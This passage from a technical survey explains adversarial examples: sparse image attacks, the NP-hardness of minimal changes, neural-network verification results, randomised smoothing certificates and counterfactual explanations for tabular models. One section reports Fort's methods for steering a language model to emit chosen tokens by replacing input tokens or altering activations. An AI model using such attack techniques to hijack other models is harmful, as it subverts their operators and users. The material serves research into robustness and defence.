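For d = 50,176 and k = 10, finding the ten best inputs takes about 777,000 queries, but finding any ten of the best 1,000 takes only about 1,480. If the number of useful inputs, m, grows in proportion to d, the number of queries hardly depends on d, because the fraction of inputs that are useful stays the same.

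An attack with access to gradients can also replace the ℓ0 count with a smooth function. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) uses Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), where δᵢ is the change to input i and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the sum approximates the count but has a gradient. Minimizing this function alone leaves tiny changes on all the inputs, so after each gradient step the attack resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the network is misclassifying the image and lowers it otherwise.

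On four CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness, σ-zero changed a median of 11 to 32 of the 3,072 colour values. On ImageNet, it changed a median of 5 of the 150,528 values for an ordinary ResNet-18, and 3 to 23 for three robust networks. Images that a network already misclassified count as needing no changes, which lowers these medians.

Smooth functions can also count the groups of inputs that change. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi et al., 2025) divides an image into overlapping windows and penalises the number of windows that contain any change. Changing neighbouring pixels then adds a smaller penalty than changing the same number of scattered ones, so the attack alters coherent patches.

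### As many changes as classes

ReLU networks consist of many linear pieces. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue on theoretical grounds that if such a network has m classes, changing about m inputs should be enough to make it assign any label to any image.

Suppose a network outputs m scores for an image x, and we want to give x a particular label by changing only m of its inputs. Near x, the scores depend linearly on those m inputs. Producing a given small change in the scores therefore means solving m linear equations in m unknowns, which is almost always possible.

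Next, we draw a straight line from x to y and record how the scores change along it. We then start from x again and reproduce those scores step by step, changing only the free inputs and using new equations for each linear piece. The altered x ends up with exactly the same scores as y, and so the same label, even though all its other inputs are unchanged.

The ℓ0 count stays at m however many steps this takes, because every step changes the same inputs. This argument fails for ℓ2, where many small steps can add up to a long change. With exactly m free inputs, the path can get stuck at the border between two linear pieces, so the researchers allow one more free input. They have not proved that the method always succeeds, because they could not rule out that the steps become ever smaller and stop short of y.

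This argument only requires d to be larger than m, but in a simpler model, fewer inputs have to change as d grows. Suppose 20 flat boundaries divide the space into about a million cells. A large enough change to one input leads to a cell that depends only on the signs of that input's 20 weights, so reaching every cell this way takes more than a million inputs. Changing two inputs in different proportions can reach 40 cells, so the 31,125 pairs among 250 inputs could in principle reach every cell. In a random example of this size, the pairs reached about 35% of the cells, and the share rose quickly as d increased.

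Shamir and colleagues tested the main argument on a small network that sorts 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into ten classes. By changing eleven pixels in an image of a 7, they made the network give it the scores of each of the other nine digits in turn. They used the same eleven pixels each time, and failed when they could change only ten.

Both arguments let the inputs take any value, and the researchers did not determine how limits on those values would change the results. In the linear example with equal weights, eleven values would each have to move by about 35 to cancel the score, which is seven times the distance from black to white. The results for VGG-16 suggest that limits have a smaller effect in real networks, where the weights are uneven. SparseFool, which keeps pixel values within limits, had to change 0.18% of the pixels, about five times the 0.037% that the ℓ1 attack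 changed without limits, although the two figures come from different algorithms.

The number of classes is also a poor guide to the number of changes. σ-zero keeps every value within its allowed range, so its median numbers of changes can serve as a rough check. On CIFAR-10, where the argument suggests eleven changes, the medians were 11 to 32. On ImageNet, where it suggests about 1,000, they were 3 to 23. σ-zero counts any wrong label as a success, which is easier than producing a chosen one. But even an attacker who wants a chosen label only needs that label's score to exceed the others, and doesn't have to match all 1,000 scores of another image.

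### From one pixel to fifty

The best-known sparse attack changed a single pixel. Shamir and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Su and colleagues used it to alter the labels of most CIFAR-10 test images. Modas and colleagues later ran the attack on 100 images per network, increasing the number of pixels it could change until it succeeded. On two CIFAR-10 networks, it needed a median of 0.15% and 0.2% of the 1,024 pixels, or about two pixels. On handwritten digits, it needed 9.4%, or about 74 pixels, compared with 13 for SparseFool. The attack uses evolutionary search, which took two to five minutes per image, and Modas and colleagues considered it too slow to run on ImageNet.

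Newer measurements cover 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack called GRS that swaps pixels, much as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to suggest the swaps. The attack may give up to k pixels any colour:

| Network | Pixels allowed | Share of image | Images still labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 0.5% | 6.0% |
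| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, nine trained for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ robustness | 20 | 2.0% | 3.1% to 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two trained against sparse attacks | 20 | 2.0% | 34.8% and 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 20 | 0.04% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, four trained for ℓ∞ robustness | 50 | 0.1% | 4.0% to 26.4% |

The ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many pixels as the CIFAR-10 ones, so the linear model with equal weights predicts that they need seven times (√49) as many changes. This is about right for the ordinary networks. Changing five pixels leaves 6.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly labelled, and interpolating between the two ImageNet results gives about 36 pixels for the same percentage. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the ImageNet network has a different design and 100 times as many labels.

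Gradients poorly predict the effect of changing only a few pixels, because they describe small changes and a sparse attack may turn a dark pixel white. Partway through a search, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing another pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 for the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 for the ImageNet networks. On two of the robust ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that changing the top 0.1% of pixels would help the attack, but on average it hurt the attack. The networks were also least linear in the pixels with the largest gradients, so uneven gradients can make sparse changes look more effective than they are.

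The actual effects, by contrast, were nearly additive. When the search removed one changed pixel and added another, the combined effect closely matched the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 or more. This helps explain how a search can succeed after a few thousand swaps despite the vast number of possible sets of pixels.

GRS therefore uses the gradient only to propose changes. It favours pixels with large predicted effects without always taking the top ones, sets each new pixel to the extreme colour indicated by the gradient's signs, and keeps a swap only if the actual loss improves. A version that kept every swap failed on 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images. The full version roughly matched or beat the standard combination of three attacks in 17 of 18 settings, using less than half of that combination's maximum computation.

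### Between sparse and dense

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but not how the attacker distributes it. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether ℓ1 attacks depend on a few large changes. They ran three attacks on six ordinary networks with the usual ℓ1 budget and also capped the change to any single colour value.

In all 18 combinations, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. On ImageNet, the total budget was 20, enough to turn 20 values from black to white. With a cap of 4/255, an attacker has to change at least 1,275 values to use the whole budget. One attack on a ResNet-50 succeeded on 85% of images under this cap, compared with 89% without it. The attack has to account for the cap during its search, since clipping a finished perturbation reduced success by up to 88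 percentage points more than searching with the cap did.

In a linear model, the effect of an ℓ1 attack is the budget times the average weight of the inputs it uses. The results therefore suggest that these networks have many inputs with weights large enough for the attack, and do not depend on a few extreme ones. Very large changes may also be less effective than the gradient predicts, which could also explain the results. Modas and colleagues had earlier found, similarly, that limiting each change to about 25 brightness steps hardly increased the number of pixels SparseFool needed on 100 ImageNet photographs. Networks with adversarial training varied more in Shirian and colleagues' test, so no single cap suits every model.

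Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2 give intermediate results. For a linear score with an ℓp budget and no limits on the inputs, the best change to each input is proportional to |w|^(1/(p − 1)), where w is its weight. An input with twice the weight of another changes twice as much when p is 2, four times as much when p is 1.5, and 1,024 times as much when p is 1.1.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured how p affects the sparsity and smoothness of perturbations on nine network designs and four image datasets. For each p, they set the budget to reduce the network's accuracy to a third of its normal level. They assessed sparsity with two measures of how unequally the total change is distributed, rather than the ℓ0 count, which treats an invisible change to a pixel the same as a large one. They also measured how smoothly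 each perturbation varied across the image. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness was usually at a p of 1.3 to 1.5, though the optimum depends on the network, the dataset and how much one values each property.

A network that withstands one kind of change well may not withstand another as well. In the CIFAR-10 rankings from *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), the network ranked first for ℓ0 is not among the top nine for ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

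### Text and other discrete inputs

Some inputs, such as the features a malware detector looks for in a program, can only be present or absent. Every change then has size 1, so the ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms of a perturbation are equal and an attacker can't replace a few large changes with many small ones.

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and an attacker can only replace one token with another. But the model turns each token into a list of numbers called activations, and an attacker who can reach these numbers can change them gradually. This is possible in some systems that feed images or retrieved documents into a language model as activations.

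*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compared token replacement and changes to activations in a model with 70 million parameters and 512 activations per token. The goal was to make the model continue a random text with an exact series of randomly chosen tokens. To replace tokens, Fort tried the whole vocabulary in the first position, kept the best token and moved on to the next position. This took 8 to 12 replacements for every output token. Changing the activations of a single token by gradient descent was enough to control about 24 output tokens.

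Fort attributes this difference of more than 200-fold to the amount of information the attacker controls. Choosing one token from the vocabulary takes about 16 bits, while 512 activations of 16 bits each contain 8,192 bits. For each bit of output, the attack on activations needed about 22 bits of input, and the attack on tokens needed 8 to 12. Continuous inputs therefore give the attacker many more bits to work with, but they aren't easier to exploit per bit than discrete ones. The greedy search may have missed better combinations of tokens, so attacks on text could need fewer bits than measured.

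In Fort's experiments on five models from the same family, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, an attacker had to change 15 to 24 activation values to control one output token. Each token is a choice among about 50,000 classes, so matching every class's score, as in Shamir and colleagues' argument, would take about 50,000 values. The number of values needed was much closer to the number of bits that specify a token, about 16, than to the number of classes. But Fort set no limit on how far the activations could move, so these results measure how much an attacker can control, not how close the nearest adversarial example is.

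## Finding the smallest change and proving that none is smaller

A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary. When an attack fails, a change that fools the network may still exist, so the network's measured accuracy under attack may be higher than its accuracy against the best possible attack. Establishing the exact distance requires finding a change of that length that alters the network's classification and proving that no shorter change does.

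### Easy and hard models

The minimum change problem asks whether some change of cost at most k alters the model's answer. Checking a proposed change takes only one run of the model. The class NP consists of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

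Artelt and colleagues collected the known results for different models, most of which assume yes/no inputs:

| Model | Minimum change problem |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time |
| Single decision tree | polynomial time |
| Nearest neighbours, ℓ2 distance | polynomial time for a fixed number of neighbours |
| Nearest neighbours, ℓ1 distance or yes/no inputs | NP-complete |
| Several linear classifiers combined | NP-complete |
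| Sum of decision trees | at least as hard as NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds £40,000, until it reaches a leaf with a label. For each leaf with the wanted label, one can compute the smallest change that moves the input to that leaf, and take the smallest of these. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 such calculations. If 100 such trees vote on the label, the result depends on one leaf from each, which gives up to 10^300 combinations.

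Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that, for a classifier that copies the label of the single closest training example, the difficulty of finding the smallest change depends on the distance used. In ℓ2 distance, the points closer to example a than to example b lie on one side of a flat boundary, so the points closest to a form a convex region with flat sides. A computer can quickly find the point in that region nearest to the input x, and repeating this for every example with another label gives the smallest change. In ℓ1 distance, the boundaries bend, the regions need not be convex, and the problem is NP-complete, even though the input dimension d is the same.

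Extra conditions can also make the problem hard for models where it is otherwise easy. Artelt and colleagues list a result that the problem is NP-complete for linear classifiers when the altered input must also pass a plausibility test carried out by a ReLU network.

These results describe how the work grows, so they matter little when d is small enough for a computer to try every combination.

### A logic puzzle as a network

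To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers usually show that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. Artelt and colleagues use 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or c)

Their construction turns the formula into a small ReLU network. It has six yes/no inputs, one for each of a, not-a, b, not-b, c and not-c, and all six start at 0. One hidden unit per bracket checks whether anything in the bracket is on:

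- max(0, 1 − a − b − c)
- max(0, 1 − not-a − not-b − c)

Three more units detect contradictions. For example, max(0, a + not-a − 1) is 1 only if a and not-a are both on. The network adds up all five units, and a total of 0 gives the wanted label.

The total is initially 2, because neither bracket contains anything switched on. Switching on c satisfies both brackets and brings the total to 0, so the smallest change has size 1. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments, and its network reaches 0 only if one of them satisfies the formula. A fast algorithm for the minimum change problem would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. The difficulty here comes entirely from finding an input with the wanted label, at any distance.

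### How hard it is to come close

Even a change slightly larger than the smallest one, which would often be good enough, can be hard to find. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Weng and colleagues for ReLU networks and ℓ1 distance. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a change less than about ln n times the smallest one, where n is the number of neurons. In the worst case, a polynomial-time algorithm may therefore return a change about 9 times as large as necessary for a network with 10,000 neurons, and about 14 times for one with a million.

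In January 2026 Artelt and colleagues proved a limit that looks far stronger. Wachter and colleagues minimise the sum of a squared penalty and the distance from the original input. Again unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sum within a factor of 2^p(n) of the smallest, for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the model. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes/no inputs.

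The proof, in the paper's appendix, multiplies the output of each hidden unit by a large number M. An input that satisfies the formula has no penalty, so its sum is just the size of the change, at most 6 in the example. Any other input has a penalty of at least M². To rule out a guarantee within a factor of 1,024, M has to be about 79.4, which makes M² about 6,300, more than 6 × 1,024 = 6,144. An algorithm with that guarantee would then have to return a satisfying input whenever one exists.

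The exponential gap therefore comes almost entirely from the penalty. The distance cannot differ exponentially when inputs are yes/no, because every successful change flips between 1 and d inputs and so is at most d times as large as the smallest. The theorem means that no fast algorithm can guarantee to find a counterfactual for every such model. It does not imply that the counterfactuals people find are exponentially larger than necessary, and Artelt and colleagues state that the question remains open for continuous inputs.

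### Exact solvers

Fixing which ReLU units are on (passing their input through) and which are off makes the network linear and the problem easy. But large networks have too many combinations to try them all. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) analyses a network for handwritten digits with 230,000 units, which has 2^230,000 combinations of on and off units.

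Exact solvers avoid checking most of these combinations by using branch and bound. The solver takes a region around the input, such as all images within an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255, and computes a lower bound on the current label's lead over every other label. If the bound is positive, no change within the region alters the label. Otherwise, the solver picks a unit that could be on or off, splits the problem into those two cases and bounds each one. It also runs attacks during the search and stops if one succeeds.

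For example, suppose the lead is max(0, x) − x + 0.5, and x can be anything from −1 to 1. Taken separately, the first term is at least 0 and the second at least −1, so the lower bound is −0.5, which is too low to prove that the lead stays positive. Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. The lead is exactly 0.5 when x is positive, because the unit is on and the first two terms cancel, and at least 0.5 when x is negative and the unit is off. Modern solvers wouldn't need the split, because they can replace max(0, x) with the lower bound x before adding the terms.

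A verifier checks one radius at a time. A binary search for the smallest change can halve the range of possible distances with each check, so ten checks narrow it about a thousandfold.

The running time depends mainly on how many units could be on or off within the region. With u such units there can be up to 2^u cases, although good bounds eliminate most of them early. A larger radius leaves more units undecided, and greater width or depth can too. The input dimension matters much more for solvers that split the input ranges, since halving each of d ranges gives 2^d boxes. De Palma and colleagues therefore split on units when d is high.

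A solver can also run out of time, which proves nothing either way. De Palma and colleagues show this problem in a small network that takes nine medical measurements. The standard method for verified explanations tests which measurements can vary without changing the diagnosis, and it counts a measurement as important if the solver times out. It selected three measurements, two of them only because of timeouts. When the researchers instead marked measurements that timed out as unknown and let them vary in later tests, the solver found real changes in diagnosis for one of those two and for another measurement that the standard method had classed as unimportant.

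### The scale of exact verification in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 solvers performed on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108. The winner's results on some of the problem sets were:

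| Networks | d | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet, residual | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

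The share of unsettled problems does not rise steadily with d. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs and 300 hidden units, yet early solvers took from seconds to days on their problems and never finished some of them. In 2026, three solvers settled all 186 with a time limit of about two minutes per problem. Some of the VGG-16 problems let a single pixel change and others all 150,528 values, but that result is harder to interpret because Ladner and colleagues do not give the radii, and proofs become easy if the radius is small enough.

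Another set of networks separates the effect of d from that of network size. Researchers trained six networks to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, it timed out on 6.6% of images for one network and 14.3% for a wider version. On TinyImageNet, whose images are larger, the figures were 2.4% and 4.0% at a radius of 1/255. Verification also gets harder when a network is rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided units, as in one problem set, even though d and every decision boundary stay the same.

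The proofs come from complicated programs, some of which have bugs. The competition's organisers recorded 94 answers from the solver NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, but only one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding can also change the result in cases very close to a boundary, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. A longer-term aim is to require proofs that another program can check.

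### How often ordinary attacks miss

One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples only with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps within the budget. Comparing its results with the most counterexamples that any solver found gives an idea of how much an ordinary attack misses:

| Problem set | Gradient attack | Best solver |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 662 | 662 |
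| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 | 39 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 | 47 |
| Networks built from 3-SAT formulas | 34 | 50 |
| Networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples | 0 | 45 |

The attack missed very few counterexamples on ordinary image networks, though it may have missed more in the problems that nobody settled. It did worse on networks built from logical formulas, and it found none where the designers had hidden the counterexamples from this kind of attack.

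The vision transformers offer a check from the other side. Their designers removed every image on which a gradient attack succeeded, after 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, as well as the images that were easy to verify. α,β-CROWN then proved that 123 of the remaining 200 had no counterexample at a radius of 1/255, and no solver found one for any of the others. (Another solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but ten of its answers elsewhere were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.)

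These comparisons count failures at a fixed radius, so they don't measure how much longer an attack's change is than the shortest one. Measuring that would take a series of proofs at different radii for each image. For the networks trained for verification, however, the proofs give a range for the accuracy under the best possible attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved that the narrower network classifies 66.0% of images correctly under any attack. Counting the images that timed out as correct gives an upper limit of 72.6%. For the wider network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%.

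### Worst cases and typical cases

A common and well-supported objection to the hardness results is that they concern the worst networks anyone could construct, while people use trained ones. The competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN settled every one. Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for nearest-neighbour classifiers with hundreds of features and thousands of examples in under two minutes, even for the NP-hard versions of the problem. In one case, the smallest change from a handwritten 4 to a 9 flipped 13 of the 784 black-and-white pixels.

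The random two-layer networks that Bubeck and colleagues studied are nearly linear, so a single gradient step should also find a change close to the shortest one. This is part of the average-case analysis that Artelt and colleagues call for, but it does not cover training.

However, hard cases do occur in trained networks. The timeouts of up to 14.3% came from networks that researchers had trained specifically to be easy to verify, which made them less accurate. The competition also tends to use problems that solvers have some chance of settling within minutes. The hardness theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network, but they don't show which networks will be difficult. The solvers' results suggest that network size, training and radius predict difficulty better than d does.

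### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the search through unit states by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the original classifier f on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this new classifier, g, not to f.

Suppose f gives the label "cat" to a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than a half. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that g then gives the label "cat" to every input within an ℓ2 distance of

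R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. The proof considers the f that would be most vulnerable to a shift of length r in a given direction. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, its boundary is a flat cut perpendicular to the shift. The noise along that direction is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so a cut that leaves a share p on the "cat" side must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. "Cat" keeps its majority until the shift reaches the cut.

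The dimension d does not appear in the formula for the certified radius, because Gaussian noise has the same spread along any direction in any number of dimensions. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16. But for a 224 × 224 colour image, the noise has a length of about 194. To certify a change of length 1.16, the classifier must tolerate random changes more than 160 times as long.

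Sampling adds computing time. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with up to 100,000 noisy copies per picture, and proposes training a second network to predict the label shares instead of sampling them. A finite sample also limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the limit is 2.5σ.

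### Why ℓ∞ certificates lose a factor of √d

Changing each of the d input values by ε produces a change of ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. The ℓ2 radius of 1.16 therefore certifies changes of up to about five brightness steps per value in a 32 × 32 colour image, but only about three-quarters of a step in a 224 × 224 one. Certifying the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 at the larger size with p = 0.99 would require a σ of about 5.2, five times the range from black to white.

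Several groups asked in 2020 whether a different kind of noise could do better. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each input value. Suppose f decides by the sum of all the values. As in the worked example for linear classifiers, noise changes this sum by only about σ√d, while a change of ε to every value shifts it by εd. The shift matches the noise once ε reaches about σ/√d, so no method that holds for every f can certify a much larger change. For two classes and p = 0.99, their bound is 7.1σ/√d, about three times what Gaussian noise achieves. For uniform noise, the limit is much lower, proportional to 1/d.

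Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extended the result to any noise distribution. If the guarantee has to hold for every f, the noise around x must be hard to tell apart from the noise around any x + δ within the budget, because otherwise some f could give the two different labels. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows shifts of ℓ2 length about ε√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions. The noise has to make all of them hard to detect, so its variance per pixel must grow in proportion to ε²d.

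The constants in this theorem are loose. For a budget of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image, with p at 75% and the runner-up at 25%, it requires a standard deviation of at least 0.6 per value, but Gaussian noise needs 18. The theorem therefore does not rule out better noise at this size, but *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reports that Gaussian noise is optimal in how its certificates depend on d.

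ℓ2 certificates need not shrink with d in the same way. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius that is the product of 5/√d and the radius of a ball containing a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius grows as σ√d, so the √d terms cancel and the limit is about 5σ for any large d.

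### Larger images can tolerate more noise

Blum and colleagues conclude that the required noise will eventually drown out the image, but whether it does depends on how much of the image is redundant. Suppose someone enlarges a 32 × 32 picture to 256 × 256 by copying each pixel 64 times, and f averages each block before classifying. Averaging 64 independent noise values makes the noise eight times smaller, so f can tolerate the eightfold increase in σ that the theorem requires with no loss of accuracy. The ℓ2 radius and √d both grow eightfold, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

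According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images allow more noise and so a larger radius. Projected randomised smoothing, which *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) cites, applies a similar idea to data that lie near a flat subspace with a small number of dimensions, m. If f discards everything outside that subspace, the noise that remains has a length of σ√m instead of σ√d. If accuracy depends only on that length, σ can be √(d/m) times as large, and the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√m instead of 1/√d.

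Photographs fit this assumption only roughly. They vary mostly along a few directions but do not lie in one flat subspace with so few dimensions. A projection that removes most of the noise may also remove detail the classifier needs.

The barrier applies to certificates that use only the share of noisy inputs that f assigns to each label. A method that collects more information about how f responds to noise can sometimes certify a larger radius. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* mentions one such method that is 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* names another, double sampling, as a possible solution to the dimension problem.

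## Searching for counterfactual explanations in tabular data

Wachter and colleagues' gradient-based search minimises a penalty plus the distance from the original input. Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues point out in *FIMAP* that the search is slow because it can get stuck at a poor local minimum and so has to be restarted from several points.

Tables of personal data often have only ten or twenty features, but finding a counterfactual explanation can still be hard. Some features are categories, some can't change, and the person who receives the explanation can act on only a few.

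### Features that cannot move freely

In *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros (2023) let users specify whether each feature may rise, fall or change at all, and their search never proposes a forbidden change. For example, a user can specify that age may only rise.

Other rules link several features. For instance, a person can't gain a degree without also getting older. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) trained a network to generate counterfactuals and penalised it for breaking such rules, though the penalty didn't prevent every violation. On Adult, a set of census records used to predict who earns over $50,000, 83% of the network's counterfactuals obeyed the rule about age and education, compared with 70% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison and 12% for the random search in DiCE, an open-source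 toolkit.

Categorical features can also make the input dimension d larger than the number of features. A common encoding gives each category its own input, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. In one of Markou and colleagues' datasets, this encoding turned 41 features into 164 inputs. There are still only 41 values to choose, and switching a feature from one category to another changes two inputs.

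Virgolin and Fracaros measure change with Gower's distance, which handles both numerical and categorical features. It divides each numerical change by that feature's range, counts each changed category as 1, and averages over all features. If an application has ten features, and the job changes from temporary to permanent while income rises by a tenth of its range, the distance is (1 + 0.1)/10, or 0.11, nearly all of it from the job. A change of category therefore adds as much to the distance as moving a number across its entire range, however easy or hard the change is to achieve.

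### One loan, three answers

Suppose a bank's model adds up points, and an applicant is 14 points short. Paying off £1,000 of debt earns three points, £1,000 of extra income earns two, and £1,000 of extra savings earns one. The applicant owes only £4,000, so paying off debt can earn at most 12 points. The best advice depends on the norm:

| Norm minimised | Debt | Income | Savings | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
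|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | no change | +£7,000 | no change | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| ℓ1 | −£4,000 | +£1,000 | no change | 2 | 5 | 4.12 |
| ℓ2 | −£3,000 | +£2,000 | +£1,000 | 3 | 6 | 3.74 |

(ℓ1 and ℓ2 are in thousands of pounds.)

Minimizing ℓ1 distance changes the most effective feature as far as it can go before changing the next. Minimizing ℓ2 distance changes every feature in proportion to its effect on the score, so with 20 adjustable features it would usually change all 20.

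Virgolin and Fracaros argue that people can realistically work on only a few features, even if the total change is then larger, so they add an ℓ0 term to the distance. This term can't be used alone because it counts how many features change, not by how much. Saving an extra £14,000 and earning an extra £70,000 each count as one change.

### Dividing the space and sampling it

In *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations*, Becker, Burkart and colleagues map the whole input space in advance. They halve the range of each of the d features, which produces 2^d boxes, and classify ten random points in each box. If the labels in a box differ, they divide that box again. To explain a decision, they look for the nearest box with a different label.

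One round of halving produces 16 boxes for four features and 16,384 for 14. A second round could produce 268 million boxes for 14 features. The shallowest map took 0.3 seconds to build for four features and about 17 minutes for 14. Building the map at the next level of detail took more than an hour for 13 or 14 features. Becker and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about 12 to 15 features.

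Once the map exists, each search takes milliseconds. Wachter and colleagues' method needs no map, but each search took 0.5 seconds with two features and 6.9 seconds with 14. It usually found closer counterfactuals. On Adult, which has 14 features, its average distance was 0.59, compared with 2.19 for the map. Ten points can also miss a small region. If 5% of a box has a different label, all ten points miss that part 60% of the time.

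The growing spheres method needs no map or gradient. It samples points at increasing distances from the input until one has a different label. Suppose the boundary is flat. If the change can be twice as long as the shortest one that changes the label, about one random direction in 17 works with ten features, and one in 95 with 20. If the change can be only 10% longer than the shortest, one direction in 62 works with four features, one in 19,000 with ten and one in 170 million with 20. Random sampling can therefore find a counterfactual in an ordinary table, but it is unlikely to find one nearly as close to the input as the nearest.

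Genetic search keeps a population of candidates, combines pairs of them, makes random changes and retains the best. Virgolin and Fracaros's version, CoGS, changes each of the d features with probability 1/d, so it changes one feature per candidate on average, however many there are. On five datasets and two kinds of model, CoGS and DiCE always found a counterfactual, but DiCE's were substantially further from the original inputs. Growing spheres found one for 25% to 100% of people, depending on the dataset and model. It is designed for numerical features, so the researchers had to code categories as numbers and round the result.

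### Choosing each query

If every query costs money, a search can use the answers it already has to choose the next query. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) does this by fitting a smooth probabilistic model to the labels seen so far. The method favours points that are likely to be near the decision boundary, close to the original input and changed in few features. It treats categorical features as continuous at first, then tries whole values.

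They explained the decisions of a random forest for 100 inputs from each dataset. The table shows the average number of queries and, in brackets, the average ℓ2 distance, computed after dividing each feature by its standard deviation. BayCon is an earlier method that also models the answers, and MOC is a genetic search.

| Data | Features | Growing spheres | MOC | BayCon | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
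| Blood | 4 | 30,633 (0.65) | 504 (1.80) | 1,091 (0.82) | 63 (1.83) |
| Diabetes | 8 | 27,463 (3.20) | 1,753 (2.09) | 1,239 (2.04) | 72 (2.46) |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 36,803 (2.62) | 890 (3.36) | 2,045 (2.42) | 67 (2.45) |
| KC2 | 21 | 79,763 (9.59) | 1,104 (11.87) | 3,730 (2.57) | 57 (4.05) |

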